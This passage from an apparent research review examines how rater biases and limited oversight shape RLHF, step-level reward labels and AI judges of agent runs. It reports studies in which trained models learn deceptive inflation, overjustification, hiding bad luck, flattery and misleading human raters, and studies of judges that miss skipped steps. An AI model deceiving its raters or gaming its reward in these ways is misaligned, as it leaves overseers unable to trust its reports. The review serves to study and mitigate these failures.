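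Distrustful raters can also teach an agent the wrong behaviour, however. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, and a distrustful rater assumes that the agent did nothing. The agent therefore learns to produce a long log that the rater would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up real performance so that raters don't underestimate it. In the opposite case, deceptive inflation, the agent gains a higher grade by making raters overestimate its performance. They prove that when raters' partial views cause them to grade the wrong behaviour above the best one, an agent that maximises those grades must engage in overjustification, deceptive inflation or both.

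In another of their examples, an agent can't control its luck but may control whether the rater finds out about it. Training then favours an agent that will "hide bad luck" and give something up to reveal good luck. This is another reason for raters to ignore luck if they can, since the agent would gain nothing by hiding bad luck that didn't lower its grade.

Lang and colleagues also asked whether developers could correct for a rater's partial view if they knew about it. In four small tests with simulated raters, ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour every time. Training that accounted for what the rater saw and believed produced the right behaviour in three of them, though Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of these successes was luck. The fourth failed because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so developers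 cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much the rater would object to switching them off. Developers would also need to know what each rater believes when seeing a given record, which is much harder to establish for a person than for a simulation.

### Approval and correctness

Lang and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and Liang and colleagues used a shop whose customers could check nothing themselves. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show the same effect on tasks that people could check. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program.

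After RLHF, raters' approval of the answers rose by 9.4 percentage points with a general reward model and by 6.0 with one built for the task. Their approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points. Correctness barely changed. With the general reward model, raters approved 70% of the wrong answers, up from 47% before RLHF.

These figures now look unreliable. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the experiment can't show how far ordinary training pushes approval above correctness.

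One of its findings doesn't depend on the disputed training. Before any RLHF, raters misjudged 41% to 43% of the answers about passages. Each question had only two options, so guessing would have been wrong 50% of the time. With three minutes to read a long passage, raters evidently relied heavily on the model's own argument.

Evidence from widely used systems supports this, though it concerns agreement with the user more than forecasts of results. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, though the withdrawal alone doesn't show that raters caused the problem.

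Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the conditions that connect preference data to changes in the reward and then in the model's behaviour. The standard mathematics of RLHF shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering and half are frank, both kinds are equally useful, and raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the flattering answers get a reward about 0.4 points higher. If training fully optimises the reward, it multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by

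e^(difference in reward / strength of the penalty)

where the penalty is the one that limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. With a strength of 1, the share of flattering answers rises to 60%, the same as the raters' preference. With a strength of 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, and 98% of the answers become flattering.

### Giving suspect grades less weight

If raters' errors have a recognisable pattern, developers might be able to correct for them during training. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this by changing one number in the Bradley–Terry formula:

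P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

The number β is called the rationality parameter. A high β means that the rater reliably picks the answer with the higher reward. If β is 0, the rater picks at random, and the comparison says nothing about the rewards. Developers usually give every comparison the same β, but Horter and colleagues set it separately for each one:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

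Here D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that bias affected the rater's choice, θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so a comparison with a D of 0.2 kept nearly all its weight (β = 0.998) and one with a D of 0.6 lost nearly all of it (β = 0.002). These settings come close to deleting the comparisons that the judge rates as probably biased.

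They tested the method on questions that tend to lead people into well-known errors. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and three quarters of the training comparisons favored the biased answer. Mistral-7B, a small language model, initially chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training with β fixed at 1 lowered that to 1.8%, while training with the adjusted β raised it to 67.6%. Lower fixed values worked no better than 1, which makes sense because they reduce trust in every comparison equally, so the comparisons favoring the biased answer still outweigh the rest.

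Horter and colleagues generated the preferences themselves, rather than collecting them from biased people, by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases. The method also works only where the judge can recognise the bias. For the four biases on which the judge did little better than guessing, or worse, the method improved on ordinary training by at most one percentage point.

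Neither of Horter and colleagues' two datasets tests outcome bias. The smaller one covers eight other errors, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, but not hindsight bias. The larger one covers 29 of the 30 biases tested in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), including hindsight bias. In the hindsight bias test, a model reads how some evaluators assessed a quantity and has to say what figure they estimated. One version also gives the true figure, which the evaluators didn't know, and the model shows hindsight bias if its answer moves toward that figure. The task doesn't involve grading a decision. It resembles Fischhoff's third experiment, in which students who knew how a war had ended guessed what uninformed students would say.

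Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, an error that checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and doesn't cover outcome or hindsight bias.

Reducing the weight of suspect grades would be harder for both problems in the shop. A customer who believes a false claim about 8K may be reasoning well from bad information, so an AI judge given only the conversation would find nothing irrational in the customer's preference. It would need the product table to detect the error. Once the customer has seen the result, a low rating is fair if the chatbot had information showing that the television was unsuitable, but biased if the television broke by chance. The customer can be equally disappointed and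 give the same rating in both cases, so the judge has to find out what information the chatbot had when it gave the advice.

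## How much of a step-by-step grade comes from the final answer

An unhappy customer's rating doesn't show whether the chatbot misread the product table or the television broke. A developer could find out by grading the chatbot's work one step at a time, checking whether it looked up the right product, read the entry correctly and reported what it found. The result can still affect these grades, because whoever labels the steps usually knows the right final answer, and some methods derive the labels from that answer alone.

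### Labellers who knew the answer

In early studies of process supervision, people labelled steps in solutions to mathematics problems. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions.

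Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder collection. They withheld the reference solutions to avoid biasing labellers toward one way of solving a problem, but provided the correct final answer because it could help labellers clear up their own misunderstandings. To earn a positive label, a step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and had to make progress toward the solution.

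Labellers in both studies could compare a solution's ending with the right answer, so hindsight could have affected their labels. Suppose a model solves the fraction problem by trying numerators one at a time, which is slow but valid. A labeller may call this start reasonable if they see the solution end at 14, but unreasonable if they see it end at the wrong number. Under Lightman and colleagues' instructions, an unreasonable step gets a negative label. Similarly, Fischhoff's students found the British officers' caution more relevant after learning that the British had won. Neither labelling study included labellers who worked without the answer, so we can't tell whether hindsight affected the labels or by how much.

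Knowing the final answer also helps labellers catch errors they would otherwise overlook. A wrong answer means that at least one step is wrong, although it doesn't show which one. A right answer is weaker evidence that the steps are correct, because errors can cancel out, as the two sign errors did. By Baron and Hershey's rule, the final answer adds nothing for a labeller who can check every line, because that labeller has all the information the model used, but this holds only if the labeller misses nothing.

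Labellers also find solutions with right answers harder to judge. Two of Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time when they looked for the first mistake in the training solutions. For solutions with right answers, they had to decide whether the reasoning contained any mistake. They agreed on 87% of these, but most were sound, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their agreement was only 0.34 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Uesato and colleagues think the mistakes in such solutions are subtler. If so, knowing the answer could also most easily sway labellers on these solutions.

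Reward models trained on human step labels performed better than those trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. The reward model trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it did so for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for one trained on final answers. But these scores measure only whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound.

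Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning too. A model trained only on final answers gave wrong answers about as often as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% and 22.3%). But when the answer was right, the first model's solution contained a faulty step 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. Asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, one model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still got the right number.

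### Eight more attempts from the same step

To avoid the cost of human step labels, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, calculated labels from final answers. They define a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimate it like this:

1. Cut the solution off after the step in question.
2. Have a model, called the completer, finish the solution N times.
3. Compare each of the N final answers with the reference answer.

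The results give two possible labels:

- soft label = number of completions that reach the right answer / N
- hard label = 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 if none does

Either label can be wrong about the step itself. Suppose a solution to the fraction problem contains the faulty line 5x = 6x + 14. A completer that checks its answer gets x = −14, finds that the fraction comes to 2/7 instead of 2/5, and goes back to fix the sign. If six of eight completions do this, the faulty line gets a soft label of 0.75.

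Suppose the problem is to find the last three digits of 7 raised to the power 7⁷, and a solution begins by noting that they are the remainder after division by 1,000. The completer must still work out that the remainders of powers of 7 repeat every 20 powers, and that 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 20, so the answer is 7³ = 343. If it never reaches 343, the first step gets a label of 0, even though it is true and useful.

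| Step | Is it correct? | Successful completions | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x + 14 | No | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Take the remainder after division by 1,000 | Yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

These labels still use results better than a single grade for the whole solution does, because averaging over eight attempts removes much of the luck in any one of them. The average estimates the solution's chance of success, which depends on the completer's skill and the difficulty of the remaining work as well as on the step.

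Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K by hand to check the method. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. More completions made them less accurate, apparently because more wrong steps passed. For example, if a completer repairs a mistake 20% of the time, the chance that at least one completion succeeds is 59% with four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴) and 83% with eight (1 − 0.8⁸).

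Training on the labels nevertheless worked well. Mistral-7B solved 77.9% of GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning, 81.8% after training with a reward model for final answers and 84.1% after training with step rewards. Later researchers have mostly tried to reduce the computation the method needs and the noise in its labels. *SCAN* (2025), for example, treats these as the method's two main problems.

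### Rewarding progress

A soft label credits a step for the steps before it. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two partial solutions. The next step in one lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, and the next step in the other raises it by 20. If the chances were first 60% and 30%, they are now 55% and 50%, so ranking by soft label ranks the harmful step higher.

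Setlur and colleagues instead reward the change:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

This is the advantage from the experiment with virtual dogs, applied to lines of reasoning. It gives credit to useful steps and takes it away from harmful ones, whether or not the solution eventually succeeds.

When each step is graded by how much it changes the chance of success, the final answer still determines the total. Suppose that chance starts at 30%, moves to 50% and then 45%, and reaches 100% when the last step gives the right answer. The three steps earn 0.20, −0.05 and 0.55, which add up to 0.70. Any other route from 30% to a right answer also adds up to 0.70, and any route from 30% to a wrong one adds up to −0.30. Progress rewards therefore divide the result among the steps, and sound reasoning earns nothing extra unless it makes a right answer more likely.

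Progress closely resembles regret, which compares a choice with the best one available. If the completer were a perfect solver, progress would be regret with the sign reversed. Both would then be useless for grading steps, because a perfect solver can recover from any wrong line. Every step would leave the chance of success at 100%, so a blunder would score the same as an insight. The van's regret was informative because each wasted move cost money and a collision was final, but a wrong line of algebra does no lasting harm if the solver can cross it out.

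Setlur and colleagues found that neither a very strong completer nor a very weak one could separate good steps from bad ones, because the strong one succeeded from almost any step and the weak one from almost none. When the researchers rewarded steps by a strong completer's chance of success, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question. When they used progress rewards to search for solutions, a completer of middling strength worked best. It made four attempts and kept the best one.

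Adding progress rewards to the final-answer reward, with a suitable completer, raised accuracy on MATH by more than 7 percentage points over the final-answer reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. Setlur and colleagues measured accuracy by final answers and were not trying to make every line correct. They argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a solution. Developers can accept such steps if they only want right answers, but perhaps not if they want reasoning that people can rely on.

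### Three sources of labels compared

Alibaba's Qwen team had trained reward models on completion-based labels and found that the models were poor at locating mistakes. To find out why, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared models trained on labels from completions, from an AI judge and from people (using Lightman and colleagues' data). They used two tests. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a model reads a solution and has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. A high F1 score requires doing well both on solutions with errors and on solutions without them. In the other test, a model picked the best of eight solutions, and its choice was scored only on the final answer.

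| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error (F1) | Picking a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The labels rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Human labels worked best for finding errors, despite the smaller dataset, while completions worked slightly better than the others for picking right answers. The differences in the last column are small, and all three models did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%). But a developer who looked only at that column would have chosen the labels that worked worst for judging steps.

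The labels from completions and the AI judge can be compared more directly, because they cover the same solutions. The human labels cover a different model's solutions, all to MATH problems, though being limited to MATH makes their success on other problems more impressive.

Completion-based labels did worst on hard problems, as the example with powers of 7 suggests. On the grade-school problems, they beat the human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the model trained on them accepted only 41% of the entirely correct solutions, while the model trained on the AI judge's labels accepted 97%.

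Solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step are the most direct test of whether a model grades steps or results. A model trained on Wang and colleagues' labels located the faulty step in 3.8% of these solutions, while one trained on human labels did so in 38.2%. Zhang and colleagues raised the figure to 53.9% by keeping only the training solutions for which the completions and an AI judge gave the same location for the first error, which left about 40% of the data.

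Solutions that reach the right answer are more likely to contain a wrong step when the problems are harder. In *ProcessBench*, 3.5% of right-answer solutions contained one for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, another set of competition problems. These solutions date from 2024 or earlier, and current models probably make fewer mistakes on the same problems. But a right answer still appears to be weaker evidence of sound reasoning when a problem is near the limit of a model's ability.

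Zhang and colleagues also found that a model meant to score steps can unintentionally become one that scores answers. In four published models, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of solutions. Because a solution's lowest score largely determines whether it gets picked, these models were mostly scoring the final answer. Developers had tuned them to pick right answers, which rewards scoring this way. Even when the scores do track the steps, grading written reasoning can improve how the reasoning reads without changing what the model does. This is one reason *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using step scores as the main reward.

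### What counts as a good step for an agent

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of a single agent action is less clear-cut than that of a line of mathematics, and that developers must estimate it from eventual outcomes. One reason is that an agent can't undo some actions, such as sending an email to the wrong customer. Another is that it has to act before it knows what a website or database will return, so a sensible step may achieve nothing.

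In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 agent steps from 1,000 runs by five models. They gave each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but had little effect, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

| Type of task | Wrong steps in successful runs | Wrong steps in failed runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
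|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several sources (HotpotQA) | 14.0% | 64.6% | 25.5% |
| Research with web tools (GAIA) | 12.4% | 62.6% | 27.1% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 3.8% | 31.9% | 64.3% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 8.0% | 48.0% | 47.3% |

Failed runs contain many more wrong steps than successful ones, so the result is evidence about the steps, but it's poor evidence about any particular step. If a developer marked down every step in the failed runs of the software tasks, nearly two thirds of those steps would be correct.

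The labelling rules explain part of the contrast between successful and failed runs. Once an agent made a mistake, every later step that depended on it also counted as −1 until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated, so one early mistake could produce a long series of −1s.

Under another rule, a step gets 0 instead of −1 if the agent requests a valid web address and the page turns out to be missing, because the agent couldn't have known this. The same request would presumably have earned +1 if the page had loaded and helped, so the rule reduces the effect of luck on the label but doesn't remove it.

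Hindsight could have affected these labels too, because the experts had the official solutions. They also had labels from three language models. Fan, Ye and colleagues worried that the models' labels might sway people, so they had a separate group label 100 runs without those labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 84% of steps, which suggests that the models' labels had only a modest influence. The check didn't measure how much the official solutions influenced the experts.

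Some steps are hard to label without looking ahead. Whether a search was useful may depend on whether the agent later used what it found. Fan, Ye and colleagues give this as the main reason AI models did so badly on the neutral steps, which the models often labelled as correct. Looking ahead is sensible when judging what the search contributed, but it invites hindsight bias when judging whether searching was a good idea.

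An agent can also reach a right answer in a way that should earn no credit. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, imagines asking an agent whether an employee, Morgan, could have known on 5 March that a customer was likely to leave. The agent finds a report dated 12 March that lists the customer as a risk, and answers yes. Even if yes is the right answer, the agent made its own hindsight error by using information Morgan couldn't have had.

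Flynt's method compares the log of an agent's actions with human-reviewed rules about what the agent had to check and which documents it could use. In one case study, two AI judges each scored an answer at least 0.85 out of 1. The log showed that the agent had never opened the document its answer depended on, and Flynt's method scored it 0. This kind of grade depends much less on the final answer than a completion-based label does. But someone has to work out in advance what a proper search would include, which is easier for a question about one customer than for a week of open-ended research.

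### Learning to find errors from final verdicts

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) reports that training on results alone can work very well for teaching a model to find errors, provided the model reasons in writing before it gives its verdict. This is unexpected if labels based on results judge steps badly.

The model reads a solution it didn't write, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as right or wrong, and predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training gives it a reward of 1 if that last prediction is right and 0 if it isn't, and doesn't grade the step labels. For mathematics, training used only 3,200 solutions.

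| Model | First errors in mathematics (F1), before and after | First errors in agent tasks (accuracy), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 → 77.7 | 42.5% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3 → 85.2 | 43.7% → 49.1% |

The mathematics scores come from *ProcessBench*, where 85.2 was the highest score of any trained step-scoring model in the comparison. The improvement didn't come from getting better at mathematics in general. When Fan, Cong and colleagues trained the first model to solve problems instead of checking solutions, its F1 fell to 62.8.

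This is because checking the steps is often the easiest way to predict the result. A model that notices a wrong sign in the third line will usually be right to predict a wrong final answer, so training makes it look for wrong signs more often. Fan, Cong and colleagues found that training raised the model's F1 by 13.9 points when it wrote out its thoughts before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it didn't.

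Uesato and colleagues found a hint of this four years earlier. They trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warned that the finding might not apply in other fields. In mathematics, a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a user may raise the satisfaction they report.

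Fan, Cong and colleagues make the argument precise with an inequality. In words, it gives a minimum for how much the model's written thoughts must reveal about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

- A is how uncertain the final result is before the model writes anything.
- B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's remaining rate of wrong verdicts.
- C is how uncertain the result would still be for someone who knew which steps were right.

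A, B and C are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose A is 1 bit and the model's verdicts are wrong 10% of the time, which makes B about 0.47. In mathematics, knowing which steps are right nearly determines whether the answer is right, so C might be 0.1. The thoughts must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If C is 0.6, the minimum falls below zero, and verdicts this accurate no longer guarantee that the model has learned anything about the steps.

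Even in mathematics, a model can improve its verdicts without improving its step labels. An older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly got better at predicting final results, but its ability to locate errors peaked early and then declined. Fan, Cong and colleagues suspect that it had learned to detect that a solution was wrong without locating the error. A version of the same model that had already learned to reason step by step kept improving at both. After the first model in the table was trained, people checked its written explanations for 60 mathematics solutions. The model found the first error in 47 and explained it correctly in 38.

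The gains on agent tasks were smaller and less even. A third model, Qwen3-8B-Thinking, improved by 17.2 percentage points on web research but got 3.2 points worse on questions that needed several sources. The size of the gap between mathematics and agent tasks is uncertain because the two tests use different scores and the training runs came from different kinds of work. Fan, Cong and colleagues attribute the gap to a looser link between steps and results in agent tasks. An agent may fail because it gathered too little evidence, explored unproductively or left something out. For example, if a customer service agent issues a refund without checking whether the purchase qualifies, each step it took may look reasonable, and raters have no step to label as the mistake.

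## Whether AI judges repeat the raters' errors

Suppose a developer has an AI judge grade that refund. If the customer turns out to have qualified for the money, the judge may excuse the skipped check because it caused no harm, which would be outcome bias. If the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the judge may conclude that any careful agent would have foreseen the fraud, which would be hindsight bias. A judge that reads only the agent's closing message would miss the skipped check, because nothing in that message reveals it.

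Researchers have published little direct evidence about outcome bias in AI judges. The closest test measures which tool a model chooses after reading about a lucky or unlucky run, but the model doesn't grade the run.

### Lessons from an unlucky run

Some agents write lessons about their past runs and read them before the next run. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson drawn from one piece of bad luck can lead to a worse decision. The test used 256 invented office tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that did the same job at the same cost. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

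In a scripted previous run, an agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the run either a success or a temporary error. A model read the run and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use next.

One more failure should hardly affect that choice. If a tool has succeeded in 209 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 87.1% to 86.7%. The table shows how often 11 models nevertheless chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

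| What the model had in memory | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant note | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a successful run | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failed run | 11.6% |
| The same, but the writer was told to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| A lesson from the failed run, written under a neutral instruction | 3.1% |

Good luck had almost no effect on the models' choices. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Baron and Hershey's students, by contrast, reacted to both good and bad luck.

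The instructions for writing lessons may explain part of this difference. Nakayashiki took them from ReasoningBank, a memory system that uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure. The failure instruction is to give recovery procedures, so a model may give one even when nothing needs fixing. In three lessons that Nakayashiki prints, the writer recommended switching tools after an error within a run, and the reader applied that advice to its first choice in the next run. The neutral instruction reduced the problem most. It was the same after successes and failures, and it let the writer say that nothing needed to change, but we can't tell which of those features helped.

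Some of the switching was also reasonable, since a recent failure could mean that the tool was still broken. Half of the logs ruled this out with a note that failures were independent, one-off events. In those tasks the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by only about 4 percentage points, compared with 18 points in the others, so 4 points is the safer estimate of error.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after the better one had failed. Opus wrote in one lesson that a single failure was "expected variance". Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, and telling it to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered that only to 33.1%. The same instruction eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash and had no effect on Mistral Large 4. Developers therefore can't assume an instruction that works on one judge will work on another.

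These results concern choices, and a model that picks the right tool next time might still give the unlucky run a low grade. Developers could easily test for that by giving a judge the same run with two different endings, in separate sessions, and comparing the grades. The judge wouldn't remember the first session, so it couldn't simply repeat its first grade.

### Estimating the odds after the fact

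Researchers have tested language models for hindsight bias more often, and the models did poorly in the older studies. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight psychology experiments on GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. According to Nakayashiki's summary, knowing the result affected the models' judgments of legal responsibility much more than it affected people's. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models and found every bias they looked for, including hindsight bias, in at least some of them.

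Larger models aren't reliably less prone to such errors. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight cognitive biases and found that greater size reduced bias in 39.5% of cases.

A newer test modelled on Fischhoff's experiments suggests the opposite. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In one session, a model estimated how likely a consequence was. In another, it learned that the consequence had happened and had to ignore this and estimate the probability from the situation alone. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, still overestimated the probability of the reported ending by about 9 points.

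Jhang compared how likely GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash judged a result to be with and without knowing that it had happened. In all four cases, the estimates were slightly lower on average when the model knew the result. The shortfall was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model, based on the statistical bounds. An AI judge that overcorrected like this would find a bad result slightly less foreseeable than it was and judge the agent a little too leniently.

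The instruction to ignore the result clearly affected Sonnet, whose estimates were 3.9 points higher without it. In Gemini's more thorough setting, the difference was only 0.9 points. Changing the answer format had a larger effect than the instruction had on either model. When Jhang asked Gemini, in the same setting, for five weighted estimates instead of one, the effect of knowing the result rose by 4.5 points.

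Jhang doesn't identify why the estimates were low. The situations come from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training, and the estimates a model makes without being told the outcome also vary from one session to the next. The situations were also much simpler than an agent's work. It is easier to reconstruct how likely a spilled drink was to leave a stain than what an agent should have suspected after reading 200 files. Matsuura and colleagues found shifts consistent with hindsight when models read complete timelines of patients' care, which are closer to the records a judge of agents would read.

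Models can also give a known result too little weight. In another version, Jhang told the models what had happened and asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell short of 100% by about 10 points more when asked for five estimates than when asked for one. A judge with that weakness could overlook a result that was legitimate evidence about an agent's work.

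### When the judge sees only the reply

AI judges often decide whether an agent handled a case well by reading the user's request and the agent's final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured what such judges miss by building a simulated support desk with a written procedure. The agent had to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm that the purchase qualified, refund the exact amount or pass the case on, and then reply.

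A script produced 100 faultless runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step in a faultless run and replaying it. Some faults made the result wrong, such as refunding the wrong amount, while others didn't, such as skipping the eligibility check for a customer who qualified. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the reply was identical to that in the original run.

A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, read only the request and the reply. It flagged 84% of the faults that broke the result and 45% of those that didn't. But it also flagged 33% of the faultless runs, and as many as 76% in some kinds of case, so the 84% may overstate how well it detects faults. For example, a judge that flags every refund with a restocking fee will flag any that contain a planted fault, whether or not it detects the fault.

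Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination, removes this effect:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their faultless originals flagged

A judge that flags 73% of a set of faulty runs and 73% of the originals scores 0, because it hasn't distinguished between them. A perfect judge scores 1. The table compares the judge that saw only the reply with the same model when it could see every step and had instructions to check each one.

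| Planted fault | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: paired | Step judge: flagged | Step judge: paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result intact, reply unchanged | 43% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Result broken, reply unchanged | 73% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Result intact, reply changed | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| Result broken, reply changed | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |

For faults that broke the result, the reply-only judge's paired discrimination averaged +0.393 across Mohammadi's 84 usable pairs. Fifty of these pairs came from runs that stopped early and sent the customer a holding message. They averaged +0.66, and the other 34 averaged 0. For faults that left the result intact, 50 of the 167 pairs averaged +0.16 and the rest averaged 0, giving an overall average of +0.048. The judge therefore detected unusual replies but nothing about how the agent reached them.

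The judge never saw the skipped check, so this isn't outcome bias. When the refund was wrong, the judge didn't see the true result either, because the reply stated the right amount. Lang and colleagues described the same difficulty for people who read an incomplete log. A more capable model wouldn't solve it, since two identical replies give any judge the same evidence.

Most of the improvement came from letting the judge see every step, and the rest came from telling it to check each one. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the judge scored +0.69 when it could see every step but had to assess only the reply, and +1.00 when it had to check each step. It raised no false alarms on the 100 faultless runs. But it was bad at checking the reply itself. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies, and the judge flagged one of the four every time but the other three in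 only one of 42 runs.

A judge can also fail by objecting to everything. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model given the same steps and instructions, flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every faultless one, so its paired discrimination was about zero. A developer who tested it only on faulty runs would have missed this problem.

False alarms matter even more in ordinary use, where most runs are sound. If 5% of runs contained a fault, only about 9% of the reply-only judge's flags would be correct. An agent trained on its verdicts would mostly learn which kinds of customer tend to draw flags, and would not be rewarded for checks that never show up in a reply.

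Steps are easy to check in Mohammadi's support desk, because the correct procedure fits on a page and each run contains only one fault. The step judge probably wouldn't score perfectly on long or open-ended work. In the wrong-amount cases, the refund in the log also contradicted the amount in the reply, a clue that real runs might not contain.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers often train AI judges to write a critique of two answers before choosing between them, and reward the judges when their choice matches a known preference. These critiques seem to offer a way to check the judges' reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that the critique behind a correct choice is often flawed.

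In one of their examples, an AI judge compares two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It rates both as factually correct and picks the first for its better structure. A human reviewer also preferred the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors. The judge earns full marks for its verdict although it missed the main problem.

Wang and colleagues compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique for 26% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and a small model trained as a judge for 44%. The first two were leading models in 2025, so newer ones may do better. The figures may also be too high, because a critique can count as flawed when it gives a good reason the human reviewer didn't think of.

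Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible verdicts. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, but a model can rarely guess the answer to a mathematics problem correctly. When they tested the same models on mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare.

The number of options can't be the whole explanation. Fan, Cong and colleagues' error-finding model also chose between only two verdicts, yet it learned to locate faulty steps because checking them helped it predict the result. A judge comparing two essays, by contrast, can often pick the better one from its structure or tone without checking any facts.

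To reward sound reasons directly, Wang and colleagues changed the training reward:

- wrong verdict: 0
- right verdict, but the critique misses the human reviewer's main points: 1
- right verdict, and the critique matches them: 1 + λ

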